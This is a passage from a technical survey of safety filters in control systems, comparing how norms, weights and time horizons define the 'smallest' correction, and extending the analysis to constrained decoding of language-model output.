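With weights of 1 and 16, the denominator is 1 + 4/16 = 1.25, so the correction is (0.8, 0.1). The filter changes an input more if that input does more to satisfy the safety constraint, and less if its weight is larger.

Multiplying an input by √wᵢ is equivalent to changing its units. If the engineer records braking in units a quarter of the size, full braking becomes 4 instead of 1. The car, the road and the constraint stay the same, but the corrections given by the three unweighted norms change.

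| Norm | Correction in the original units | Correction after the change, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| L2 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.1) |
| L∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/6) |

With the smaller units, the L1 filter steers fully instead of braking. The Euclidean filter gives the same correction as the weighted norm did, because measuring an input in units a quarter of the size makes its value 4 times larger and its square 16 times larger, which has the same effect as a weight of 16. An engineer who leaves out the weights therefore still sets them implicitly by choosing the units.

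Zhang and Uhlmann (2018), in *A Generalized Matrix Inverse with Applications to Robotic Systems*, show how badly a change of units can affect a controller that minimises a Euclidean norm. They simulated a robot arm with two rotating joints and one sliding joint. At each step, the controller computed the joint velocity with the smallest Euclidean length that would move the tip as required. With lengths in metres and a time step of one millisecond, the tip followed its path. When only the unit of length was changed to centimetres, the joint speeds swung wildly and the tip left the path. With a time step ten times shorter, the tip followed the path again, but the arm ended in a different posture, with its second joint at 38 degrees instead of 29.

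One proposed remedy is a calculation whose result doesn't depend on the units. Applied to steering and braking, it gives (0.5, 0.25), so each input supplies half of the required push. This rule is consistent but not neutral, because if steering were a hundred times less effective, it would still have to supply half the push, which would take fifty times the maximum steering.

A more common remedy is to scale every input by its range, as in the lorry example. Oh and colleagues did this in their racing study, where steering, throttle and brake each ran from −1 to 1. Turning the wheel from one lock to the other then counts as much as pressing a pedal from the top to the floor. The metric no longer depends on the units, but it still depends on the hardware. Fitting stronger brakes would change it, because a unit of braking would then slow the car more.

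Other filters have explicit weights, which engineers set by hand. The filter for road vehicles in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) uses a matrix of weights that is "usually chosen to be diagonal", meaning one weight per input. Weights off the diagonal make the penalty for changing one input depend on the change in another. If the squared distance is 2u₁² + 2u₁u₂ + u₂², the nearest safe action to (0, 0) is (−0.2, 0.6), so the car brakes harder than under any of the other norms and steers slightly towards the lorry. When off-diagonal weights are allowed, every action on the line u₁ + 2u₂ = 1 is the nearest safe action under some weighted norm. A reader who isn't given the weights can therefore conclude only that the "smallest" correction stops at the edge of the constraint.

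*Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) shows how weights affect an emergency manoeuvre. Its system plans the car's whole response, so it is not a filter, but it must make the same choice between steering and braking. In one worked example, a car is travelling at 5 metres per second with an obstacle one metre ahead. With equal weights on safety, stability, keeping speed and avoiding sideways acceleration, the best plan is to steer at 53 per cent of the maximum without braking. With other weights, it is to steer fully and brake at 35 per cent. Gharavi and colleagues advise choosing the weights according to the priorities of the situation, which is reasonable but still requires someone to turn those priorities into numbers.

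### Weights from the value of the task

A designer can derive the numbers from the task. The argument for choosing the nearest safe action assumed that the loss grows with distance from the proposed action, so a designer who knows how the loss grows can define distance to match.

Lin and Xu do this with the *action-value function* Q(s, a), the Q of Q-learning, here counting reward instead of cost. At the best action, Q is at a peak, so its slope there is zero and its curvature determines how much a small change costs. Lin and Xu use that curvature as the weights:

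W(s) = −(matrix of second derivatives of Q with respect to the action, at the proposed action).

If Q falls steeply when the braking changes and gently when the steering changes, braking gets the larger weight, and the filter mostly steers.

When Q is exactly quadratic, the result is exact. In that case

Q(s, â) = Q(s, a) − ½ (â − a)ᵀ W (â − a),

so the safe action with the smallest weighted distance from a is also the one with the highest value. In the example with the lorry, suppose that deviations cost the task u₁² + 16u₂². The weighted correction then costs 0.8, compared with 2.6 for the Euclidean one and 4 for braking alone. The same weights also repair the earlier Q-learning example, where they lead straight to the best safe action.

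For other functions, Lin and Xu bound the error. Let L limit how fast the curvature changes from one action to another, and let μ² be the smallest curvature in any direction. Let D be a weighted distance from the proposal within which the relevant actions lie. Then the value lost, compared with the best safe action, is at most

L D³ / (3μ³).

The bound comes from approximating Q by a quadratic. The weighted projection is the best choice for the quadratic part, so any loss comes from the remainder, which grows with the cube of the distance. Halving D therefore cuts the bound to an eighth.

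A similar comparison shows when the weighted projection is at least as good as the Euclidean one. Let δ be the weighted length of the weighted correction and βδ that of the Euclidean correction, with β greater than 1. The advantage in the quadratic part is ½(β² − 1)δ², and the weighted projection is sure to do at least as well if

½(β² − 1)δ² ≥ L D³ / (3μ³).

In the example, the left side is half of 2.6 − 0.8, or 0.9.

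Lin and Xu conclude that their method has the advantage when the constraint forces a large correction. That follows only if D stays fixed while δ grows. For this comparison, D need only be large enough to include the two corrections, so it can shrink with them. The possible error then falls with the cube of the correction and the advantage only with its square. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when corrections are small, as one would expect of a method that relies on the curvature at a single point.

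In practice, the formula for Q isn't known in advance, so Lin and Xu fit one to recorded data before the system runs, favouring functions with strong curvature that changes slowly. An error in the learned weights adds G√(2ρ)D/μ² to the bound, where ρ limits that error and G is the steepest slope of Q in the region.

Lin and Xu tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a path past spherical obstacles by setting the thrust of its four rotors. Both projections avoided the obstacles. The weighted one stayed closer to the path near them, lost less value, and took about as long to compute. They report these results only as plots, without averages over repeated flights, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The simulation departs from the theory in two ways. Its constraints include a slack variable, so the weights can affect safety after all. Its proposals come from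 a separate planning controller and may not be at the peak of the learned Q. Away from the peak, the slope of Q also matters, but the weights don't account for it.

If Q is known, a filter can choose the safe action with the highest value instead of the closest one, as Gros and colleagues proposed for Q-learning. Lin and Xu argue that this search is too slow for an aircraft because it is generally non-convex and may need many attempts from different starting points. Projection with fixed weights, by contrast, is convex if the set of safe actions is convex.

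This reply depends on computing speed, so it gets weaker as computers get faster. A better reply is that maximising Q ignores the driver's proposal, and would replace even a safe one whenever another action had a higher Q value. A weighted projection leaves safe proposals alone, whatever the weights. The driver still sets the goal, and Q is used only to trade off braking against steering, so an error in Q about where the driver wants to go does far less damage.

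*Inverse optimality* means starting with a filter and then finding an objective that it optimises. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) starts with a weighted correction, whose weights can vary with the state, and finds a long-run objective that a filter of this form maximises. Because the designer picks the weights before the objective exists, this kind of optimality can't show that the weights suit the task.

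### Weights from the effect on the machine

When the task is unknown, the filter can still measure how much a correction changes the machine's motion, and mechanics offers a natural way to do so. In the nineteenth century, Carl Friedrich Gauss described how constrained objects move, such as a bead that has to stay on a wire. *On the Mathematical Analysis and Physical Implications* (2026) quotes him as saying that the motion at every moment is "in maximum accordance with the free movement". Gauss multiplied each particle's mass by the square of its deviation from the free motion and added up the results. The constrained motion minimizes this sum, so a bead on a wire moves as if a weighted projecting filter had corrected its acceleration.

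*Efficient Constrained Dynamics Algorithms based on an Equivalent LQR Formulation* (2023) states the principle for robots as minimising the sum of squared deviations in the links' accelerations, weighted by each link's inertia. A filter could use the same weights. If it controls forces instead of accelerations, an extra force δ on a mass m changes the acceleration by δ/m, so the cost is m(δ/m)² = δ²/m. If u₁ and u₂ are forces on two carts and the first cart is sixteen times as heavy, the constraint u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 1 gives (0.8, 0.1) again. Most of the force goes to the heavy cart because a given force changes its motion less.

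This measure is attractive because nobody has to choose how to weight sliding against turning. Gharavi and colleagues' test car has a mass of 925 kg and a rotational inertia of 617 kg m², so a turning acceleration of 1 rad/s² counts as much as a straight-line acceleration of 0.82 m/s². The result is the same in centimetres as in metres, provided that the inertia is converted too.

However, the exchange rate reflects only how small a correction is in mechanical terms. For the car's centre of mass, a sideways acceleration counts as much as braking of the same size, even though braking might delay the driver by a second while the swerve means missing the exit. The measure also has no equivalent for systems without masses, such as a controller that divides a building's demand between a battery and a heat pump. A designer could instead compare the states that the two actions lead to, but those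 states may include both room temperatures and stored energy, which are again measured in different units.

### What a driver feels as interference

If a person makes the proposals, the quantity to minimize may be how strongly that person feels the filter interfering. Oh and colleagues' racing study is the most direct evidence here. They treat agency, the driver's sense of being in control, as depending on how much the system changes the driver's input, not on whether it does. They measure the change as the Euclidean distance between the driver's input and the executed one, using scaled values for steering, throttle and brake.

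The filter that stayed close to the driver's input acted during 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the one that waited until the last moment and took over. Its average change was smaller, at 0.184 compared with 0.305. Drivers felt more in control with the filter that acted more often. Oh and colleagues measured this by asking them to rate statements such as "There were times when the vehicle wasn't doing what I wanted." Drivers with no filter gave the highest average ratings for control, but the difference from the group with frequent small corrections was not statistically significant.

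This is good evidence against using the intervention rate alone to measure interference, but much weaker evidence for the Euclidean norm, because neither filter was tested with a second set of weights. A filter that makes much smaller changes by the Euclidean norm will often make smaller changes by L1 and L∞ too. To learn whether drivers mind small steering corrections more than small braking corrections, researchers would have to vary only the weights and keep the safety constraint fixed. They could then set the weights directly from the drivers' ratings.

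Another limitation is that the simulator didn't move, so the drivers couldn't feel the car brake or swerve. They did see arrows on the screen showing how far the filter had changed the steering and the pedals, so their ratings may partly reflect the display. In a real car, a small pedal correction could cause motion that feels large to the driver.

Smoothness also matters to people, and the distance from the currently proposed input doesn't measure it. Oh and colleagues measured it separately, as the change in the executed input from one step to the next and as *jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes. Both were lower with the filter that stayed close to the driver's input, probably because human hands and feet move smoothly and the filter preserved that smoothness. They also mention drivers who switch off lane-keeping assistance because it bounces the car between the lane markings,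 even though it prevents departures from the lane. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) adds a second term to the filter's objective to damp rapid fluctuations of this kind. This term has a much smaller weight than the distance from the desired input, so that the filter doesn't change safe inputs just to make them smoother.

A designer can also put the operator's needs in the constraints instead of the norm. The filter in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) minimises an ordinary squared distance. Two of its barriers keep workload between a lower and an upper bound, and a third keeps the system within a certain distance of its baseline behaviour. Reweighting the norm would not change this filter's correction, because it adjusts only one input and every norm would pick the same nearest value. Constraints also let a designer set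 a limit, such as the most work an operator should have to do, without deciding how much workload is worth how much deviation. However, the designer has to prove that there is always at least one action that satisfies all three barriers.

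## Smallest correction at each step or over the whole course

Every norm compares two actions at a single moment. A filter acts thousands of times in one drive, and each correction affects how much it will have to correct later. Making the smallest correction at each step therefore may not produce the smallest total correction.

### Braking now or later

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 50 metres from an obstacle, and its driver proposes to coast. A filter that brakes at once must slow the car at 4 metres per second squared for 5 seconds. A filter that waits one second has 30 metres left and must slow it at 6.7 metres per second squared for 3 seconds. If the brakes can manage 8 metres per second squared, a filter can wait until the obstacle is 25 metres away and then brake fully for 2.5 seconds.

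| | Brake at once | Wait one second | Wait as long as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking (m/s²) | 4 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Duration of intervention (s) | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Total change of speed (m/s) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Summed squared braking (m²/s³) | 80 | 133 | 160 |
| Distance behind a coasting car after 2.5 s (m) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| Time until the car stops (s) | 5 | 4 | 3.75 |

The filter that brakes latest interferes least if interference is measured by duration. All three filters tie on total change of speed, because each must remove the same 20 metres per second. The filter that brakes earliest interferes least if the measure is summed squared braking. Constant braking at rate b lasts 20/b seconds and gives a squared sum of 20b, so a shorter intervention always has a larger sum.

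A filter that makes the smallest safe change at each moment changes nothing while coasting is safe. This puts it in the last column, with twice the squared braking of the filter that acted at once. The lowest possible sum is about 71, which a filter would reach by braking at 5.3 and easing off steadily over 7.5 seconds.

If the obstacle is a pedestrian who may leave the road within the first second, the filter that waits may never have to act, an advantage the table leaves out. Braking at once still gives the lower expected squared sum unless the chance that the pedestrian leaves in that time is above 77 per cent. Waiting gives the lower expected total change of speed if there is any chance of this.

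### Measures over time

Let c be the distance between the proposed and the executed action at one step. The example separates five measures:

- The *size per step* is c itself. Its maximum over the drive is the hardest jolt.
- The *number of interventions* counts the steps at which c exceeds some tolerance. Dividing by the number of steps gives the intervention rate.
- The *cumulative deviation* is the sum of c, or of c squared, over all steps.
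- The *path deviation* is the distance between where the system is and where it would have been without the filter.
- The *task loss* is how much worse the outcome is by the decision-maker's own goal, such as the seconds a driver loses.

The path deviation is not meaningful after 2.5 seconds here, because the unfiltered car has hit the obstacle. The cumulative deviation has a different problem: the filter's corrections affect later proposals. A cruise control set to 20 metres per second would keep proposing to accelerate while the car was stopped in front of the obstacle, so the sum would keep growing.

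Wabersich and colleagues describe an ideal filter that minimises the total deviation. This total can be infinite, so they often need to cut it off at a finite horizon. More seriously, the filter has to know every future proposal in advance.

The ideal filter requires the future desired inputs, which are available in a simulation. In the pendulum simulation, the desired torque pushed the pendulum back and forth for six seconds. The ideal filter overrode this torque at the start to put the pendulum in a state from which it could withstand the later pushes. From 1.8 seconds on, it applied the desired torque unchanged. Its total deviation was far below that of every practical filter, and the practical filters differed little by comparison. The ideal filter could not be used with a human driver, whose future inputs are unknown, but the result shows how much larger the total deviation can be when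 a filter minimises the correction one step at a time.

### Deadlock

A robot controls its own velocity and has its goal at the origin. A round obstacle of radius 1.5 metres is centred 3 metres above the goal. The controller commands the velocity (−6x₁, −x₂), so it reduces sideways error six times as fast as height. Without the obstacle, the robot would reach the goal from any starting point.

At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), the controller commands 4.5 metres per second straight down. A safe velocity there has no downward component, so the safe velocity nearest to the command is zero, and the robot stops.

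A small nudge does not free the robot. Suppose it sits at a small angle θ to the right of the top. The downward part of the command moves it down the slope at about 4.5θ, but the sideways part pulls it back up at 6 × 1.5θ = 9θ, so it returns to the top. The filter has created a *stable equilibrium*, a resting point that attracts the system from nearby, where the controller alone had none. If the controller treated both directions equally, the pull back would be only 1.5θ and the robot would slide around the obstacle.

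The numbers come from *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020). Its quadratic program looks for the smallest command that brings the robot nearer its goal and satisfies the barrier condition, rather than correcting a separate proposed command. In the paper's simulation, even a robot that started well away from the obstacle, at (4, 4), got stuck on top of it.

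At the resting point, the smallest safe correction at each instant is 4.5 metres per second, and the filter applies it indefinitely. Steering round the obstacle would take larger corrections for a short time and none afterwards.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that when a filter minimally changes a controller that always reaches its goal on its own, it can add resting points only on the edge of the safe set, where the controller drives the system straight into the obstacle. What counts as "straight" depends on the filter's weights, so changing the weights can move these points. The points stay where they are if one changes α, which sets how early a barrier filter acts, or describes the same safe set with a different h.

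Mestres and colleagues also count the resting points for a system in the plane with one bounded obstacle. They assume that each point is either stable or a *saddle*, which the system can escape after almost any nudge. There is always one more saddle than there are stable points, so a designer may be able to eliminate the stable points but never every saddle. In three dimensions, the filter can also trap a system in endless motion. In one example, the system circles forever on the surface of a ball, whatever the value of α.

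Most remedies give up something that made the filter minimal. Reis and colleagues rotate the function that guides the robot to its goal whenever the robot nears a point where it could get stuck. This worked in their simulations, but it changes where the robot tries to go and requires the controller to store the rotation. In *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, Tan and Dimarogonas (2021) modify the quadratic program to remove all unwanted resting points inside the safe set and one type on its edge.

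*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* tunes the controller, the filter's weights and α together. Training scores each whole path by adding the final distance from the goal to the distance along the way. In obstacle-avoidance simulations, this could eliminate the stable resting points. The method is for linear systems with linear controllers, and it requires a controller that can be retuned. If the proposals come from a person, only the filter's settings can be tuned.

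### Chattering

*Chattering* is rapid switching between proposed and corrected actions. A controller drives the system towards a limit, and the filter pushes it back. The controller's next proposal is then safe, so the filter lets it through and the system approaches the limit again.

A filter that switches to a fallback policy can in theory switch infinitely often in a finite time. Wabersich and colleagues prevent this by keeping the fallback on for a minimum period, 0.01 seconds in the pendulum example. If the period is too short, the input still chatters, and if it is too long, the system rarely applies the controller's proposed input.

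Chattering wears out machines. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance among the hazards for ground vehicles and four-legged robots. Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, because engineers usually measure a model's error under ordinary inputs, and the error may be larger when the input changes very fast.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, reduce chattering by changing what a predictive filter minimises. Their filter compares the first M actions of the escape plan with the controller's proposals, not just the first one, minimising

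w₀|π(s₀) − a₀|² + w₁|π(s₁) − a₁|² + … + w_(M−1)|π(s_(M−1)) − a_(M−1)|²,

where π(sⱼ) is the action the controller is expected to propose j steps ahead, aⱼ is the planned action and wⱼ is a weight that shrinks with j. The filter estimates those future proposals by running the controller on a model of the machine. The safety constraints are the same as before, so the filter keeps its guarantee.

In the test flights, a small drone's controller tried to follow a path swinging 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 steps. The "smoothing" column shows a one-step filter with an added penalty on changes in the input.

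| | One step | One step, smoothing | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps corrected | 76 | 299 | 194 |
| Total size of corrections | 2.96 | 2.67 | 2.03 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Rate of change of the input | 30.3 | 15.9 | 6.2 |

The ten-step filter intervened about two and a half times as often as the one-step filter, but its corrections were 31 per cent smaller in total and its largest correction was 35 per cent smaller. It also reduced the drone's oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. It does this by correcting earlier, so it changes some proposals that would have been safe for the moment.

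Unlike the smoothing penalty, the multi-step approach does not penalize fast movement in itself. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the controller followed a safe path that changed direction rapidly. The multi-step filters did not intervene, while the filter with the smoothing penalty changed the controller's commands considerably.

The flights tested one simple task with a controller that engineers could simulate exactly. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that their method of predicting proposals doesn't suit human operators, because nobody can query a person for their next ten actions. A filter for drivers would need a model of the driver, and with a poor model the filter could intervene to prevent dangers the driver was about to avoid. Looking ten steps ahead also made each calculation about 60 per cent slower in simulation.

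### Smoothing the correction

A stepwise filter solves a separate problem at each update, and its objective doesn't connect one solution with the next. The executed action can therefore change abruptly even when the filter isn't switching back and forth.

Smoothing the safety filter's output with a *low-pass filter*, which lets slow changes through and damps fast ones, is an obvious but dangerous repair. The car that waits until the obstacle is 25 metres away needs full braking at once. If a low-pass filter with a time constant of half a second delays the build-up of braking, the car needs about 34 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 43 kilometres per hour.

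*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) puts the low-pass filter inside the safety constraint instead. The machine receives a smoothed input u_f that follows a command ν according to

du_f/dt = (ν − u_f)/τ.

The program chooses ν, and its barrier condition accounts for how slowly u_f responds. The input then cannot jump, and the system stays safe and within its input limits, as long as some ν satisfies all the constraints at every moment. A larger τ makes the input smoother but slower to respond. In the braking example, such a filter would have to act well before the last moment, so its intervention would be smoother but longer.

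Smoothing the measurements can be worse than smoothing the output. In the simulations of *The Space-Time Transform*, passing the measurements through an external filter before calculating the barrier condition removed the control input from that condition, so the program could no longer affect safety. Chattering fell to zero, but no runs were safe, and the system overshot the boundary by 176 metres on average.

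Some chattering comes from the length of the time step. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a filter in which an internal coefficient could jump between zero and one within a single step. The chatter disappeared with shorter steps, but a digital controller cannot make its steps arbitrarily short.

### The long-run cost that a filter minimises

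A filter that makes the smallest correction at each step might still be optimal over the whole course for some suitable cost. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* finds that, for the kind of cost it considers, a filter making twice the correction of the ordinary barrier filter is optimal over the whole course, but the ordinary filter is not.

The robot on the track shows why. Let d be its distance from the wall and u₀ the proposed speed, with α at 1. The ordinary filter executes the smaller of u₀ and d. When u₀ exceeds d, it subtracts u₀ − d, while the doubled filter subtracts 2(u₀ − d). The doubled filter maximises

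final distance + ∫ [ min(d, u₀) − (u − u₀)² / (4 max(0, u₀ − d)) ] dt,

where u is the executed speed. The first term rewards ending up far from the wall. The next rewards distance along the way, but never by more than the proposed speed. The last term penalises the squared correction, at a price that depends on how far the proposal exceeds the barrier's limit. For a proposal within the limit, the divisor is zero and any correction is infinitely expensive, so the filter leaves the proposal alone.

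The claim is easy to check. When u₀ exceeds d, executing u changes the distance at the rate −u, so the distance plus the reward collected so far changes at the rate

−u + d − (u − u₀)² / (4(u₀ − d)).

This is zero at u = u₀ − 2(u₀ − d), the speed the doubled filter executes, and negative at any other speed. If the robot is 1 metre from the wall and the proposal is 2 metres per second, the ordinary filter executes 1 metre per second and loses a quarter of a unit per second, while the doubled filter executes 0 and loses nothing.

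With a constant proposal of 2, the ordinary filter lets the robot creep up to the wall. The doubled filter stops it a metre short and would back it away if it started any closer. Few operators would call the doubled filter's correction the smaller intervention. The doubled filter is optimal only because the cost keeps falling with distance from the wall after the robot is safe.

The penalty on corrections also changes with each proposal in exactly the way needed to make doubling the correction optimal. Tripling it or multiplying it by ten is optimal too, each under a slightly different objective, so a designer cannot use this kind of optimality to choose the multiple.

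The larger correction does offer some robustness. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (Lyu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the machine delivers more or less than the commanded input. Optimal controllers for stabilising a system classically tolerate anything from half the command upwards. Inverse optimal safety filters have this full margin if both the machine's own drift and the proposals push towards danger at the edge of the safe set. If only the drift does, the input can safely be too strong, and if only the proposals do, it can safely be as weak as half the command. The paper also describes a modified filter that has the full margin in every case but uses more control effort. It counts ordinary barrier filters as inverse optimal too, but the formula it gives contains the same factor of two.

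If the task's cost is known, a designer can work in the opposite direction, from the cost to the filter. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) starts with a long-run cost, adds a term that becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set, and derives a filter from the result. This gives the cost a meaning independent of the filter, but it requires information about the task that stepwise filters were designed not to need.

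### Why a low intervention rate is weak evidence

Engineers often report the intervention rate because it is easy to count. In an hour's drive with one obstacle, the filter that brakes at once intervenes for 0.14 per cent of the time and the one that waits a second for 0.08 per cent. Both rates look excellent, but neither shows which filter braked harder. A low rate also doesn't show that a filter prevented a collision, since a broken filter that let the car hit the obstacle would have a rate of zero.

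The drone flights are stronger evidence, because the filter that acted least often had the largest total correction, the largest single correction and by far the jerkiest input. The racing drivers felt more in control with the filter that acted more often, which supports the same conclusion.

The rate also depends on the controller and the task. A cautious controller or an empty road lowers it, so two rates are comparable only for the same controller, task and starting states. They must also use the same tolerance, which is the size below which a correction is not counted. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counted a correction only if it was at least 10 per cent as large as the executed input. They reported the rate with the total correction, the largest correction and the rate of change of the input. A reader given only one of these figures could have ranked the filters in either order, depending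 on the figure.

A low share of corrected steps is useful when it means few false alarms, but an engineer can't count false alarms from that share alone. The engineer has to work out, for each correction, whether a violation would have followed without it.

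## Distance between probability distributions, and filtering text as it is generated

Every measure so far compares the action a policy proposed with the action the system executed. When a policy chooses at random, as language models usually do, a designer can compare probabilities instead. The filter changes the policy's probability distribution over actions, P, into a distribution Q that gives unsafe actions zero probability. The smallest correction is the Q nearest to P.

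### Three distances between distributions

Suppose a policy picks action A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3, C with 0.15 and D with 0.05, and only A is unsafe. B, C and D lie at distances 2, 3 and 1 from A. A mask removes A and doubles the other three probabilities. Projection replaces every A with D, the nearest safe action. A fallback filter might replace every A with C.

*Total variation* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q, however far it moves.

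*Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* looks at how many times likelier the filter has made each action, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the actions the filter executes:

KL(Q‖P) = sum over all actions a of Q(a) ln(Q(a)/P(a)).

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(P‖Q) is infinite for every safe filter here, because P sometimes picks A and Q never does.

*Transport distance* measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn P into Q. Moving an amount p over a distance d adds p × d to the total, and the transport distance is the smallest possible total.

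| Filter | B | C | D | Total variation | KL(Q‖P) | Transport distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| Projection | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| Fallback to C | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

Masking makes the smallest change as measured by KL divergence, and projection makes the smallest as measured by transport distance. Total variation is the same for all the filters. KL is lower for the fallback than for projection, although the fallback moves A's probability three times as far, because the policy was three times as likely to pick C as D and KL depends only on those probabilities, not on the distance moved.

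### Why each filter is minimal

The same filters come out nearest for any policy. Let u be the total probability that P gives to unsafe actions.

**Total variation.** Every safe filter must remove all of the unsafe probability u, so the distance is at least u. A filter that leaves safe actions alone never makes them less likely, so it removes only u and the distance is exactly u. All such filters tie for the minimum.

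**KL divergence.** Let M be the masked distribution, which gives each safe action the probability P(a)/(1 − u). Replacing P(a) by (1 − u)M(a) in the definition gives, for any safe Q,

KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖M) − ln(1 − u).

The last term is the same for every filter. The first term is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 implies that the sum of Q(a) ln(M(a)/Q(a)) is at most the sum of M(a) − Q(a), which is at most zero. The first term is zero only when Q equals M, so only masking achieves the minimum, −ln(1 − u), which is 0.69 when u is 0.5.

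A safe filter must move all the probability of each unsafe action a to safe actions, the nearest of which is a distance d(a) away. The transport distance between the original distribution P and the filtered one is therefore at least the sum of P(a)d(a) over the unsafe actions. Projection achieves this minimum by moving each unsafe action's probability to the nearest safe action.

For a filter that leaves safe actions alone, u is also the intervention rate. Total variation therefore measures how often the filter acts, while transport distance measures how far it moves actions on average. KL measures how well the filter preserves the relative probabilities the policy assigns to actions.

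Like masking, KL needs no distance between actions, which makes it attractive for words and commands. But both depend on the policy's probabilities being informative. If a policy picks an unsafe action A 999 times in 1,000, masking chooses every action from the remaining 0.1% of the probability, which may be little more than noise. If the policy always picks A, every safe distribution is infinitely far away by KL and at a total variation of 1, so neither measure can identify the closest one. The same problem arises when a driver turns the wheel to one definite angle, so a filter for drivers has to use a distance between actions.

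### Masking tokens is not masking texts

Software that reads a language model's output often needs it in an exact format, such as a database query without syntax errors. *Constrained decoding* enforces the format while the model writes. At each step, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid text, and the filter masks the rest. Valid texts here correspond to safe actions.

This is the smallest possible change to the probabilities at each step, as measured by KL divergence, but it is generally not the smallest change to the probabilities of whole texts. Suppose a model starts with token X with probability 0.9 and with Y with probability 0.1. It continues validly only 1 per cent of the time after X, and 90 per cent of the time after Y. It therefore produces a valid text starting with X with probability 0.009 and one starting with Y with probability 0.09, so only about 9 per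 cent of the valid texts it produces start with X.

Token masking still starts with X 90 per cent of the time, because either token can begin a valid text. After X, it has to force the text into one of the rare valid continuations. Over whole texts, the KL divergence from the model's own distribution is 2.31 for the nearest valid distribution and at least 4.15 for token masking. The total variation distance from the model's distribution is 0.90 for both, because token masking never makes a valid text less likely.

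To get the nearest distribution over texts, a filter must choose each token with a probability proportional to

P(token) × (probability that the model's own continuation would be valid).

Token masking replaces the second factor with 1 whenever it is above zero, so it treats 1 per cent and 90 per cent alike. Like the filter that lets a car coast until the last moment, it makes no correction at the first token, when a small one would have been enough, and needs larger corrections later.

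Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) named this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and gave an example. They asked the model Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it gets right about 90 per cent of the time without masking. Their grammar allowed 00000 and every five-digit string that starts with 1. With token masking, only 30 per cent of the strings ended in 1. The model starts with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a 0 the mask forces it to write 00000.

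Nobody can calculate the second factor exactly for a large model and an arbitrary grammar, because there are too many continuations to add up. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) gives exact methods for simple grammars, such as those with finitely many valid texts. It also proves that the bias affects a class of faster systems that use *speculative decoding*, in which the main model checks a draft of several tokens produced with little compute.

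### Correcting the bias, and what it costs

*Rejection sampling* lets the model write freely and repeats until a text is valid. This gives exactly the nearest distribution, for the same reason that redrawing single actions does, but it can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for files to test a database program, and only 2 of 500 followed the required grammar.

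Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, keeps the token mask but learns from each text it produces. Like token masking, it starts by treating every permitted token as certain to lead to a valid text. Whenever the mask removes some probability, ASAp lowers its estimate of how likely the preceding tokens were to lead to a valid text. The estimates never fall below the true values and eventually converge to them. But on some of the 36 problems tested with Mistral-7B, the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

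A closer distribution did not always give better answers. On one programming problem, ASAp produced a correct program 1,588 times in 2,000 attempts, and token masking did so 12 times. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it was correct 69 times and token masking 363 times. The nearest valid distribution keeps the model's relative probabilities for valid texts, so it helps only if the model gives better texts higher probability.

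Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a text written with token masking, cut it off partway through, and have the model write a new ending with the same masking. They then accept or reject the new version with a probability that compensates for the mask's bias. Repeating this brings the distribution steadily closer to the nearest valid one, and every intermediate version is valid. On one set of benchmarks, ten steps of their best variant cut the measured KL divergence to about a fifth of token masking's.

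They also gave the resulting test files to a *fuzzer*, a program that looks for bugs by randomly changing such files. It reached 33.7 per cent of the database program's code branches, compared with 28.3 per cent when it started from files written with token masking. Oddly, among the three variants of the method, the fuzzer reached slightly fewer branches with files from those closer to the model's distribution. Testing benefits from varied files, and the nearest distribution has only as much variety as the model provides.

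*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, a method that makes rejection sampling faster while keeping it exact. CARS lets the model write without a mask and discards invalid drafts. It also records all the invalid tokens that the model could have chosen while writing each draft, and rules them out of future drafts. One draft can therefore eliminate many thousands of invalid continuations. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on turning 1,034 questions into database queries.

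| Method | Correct queries | Drafts per question |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Ten-step method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues | 56.9% | 10.00 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

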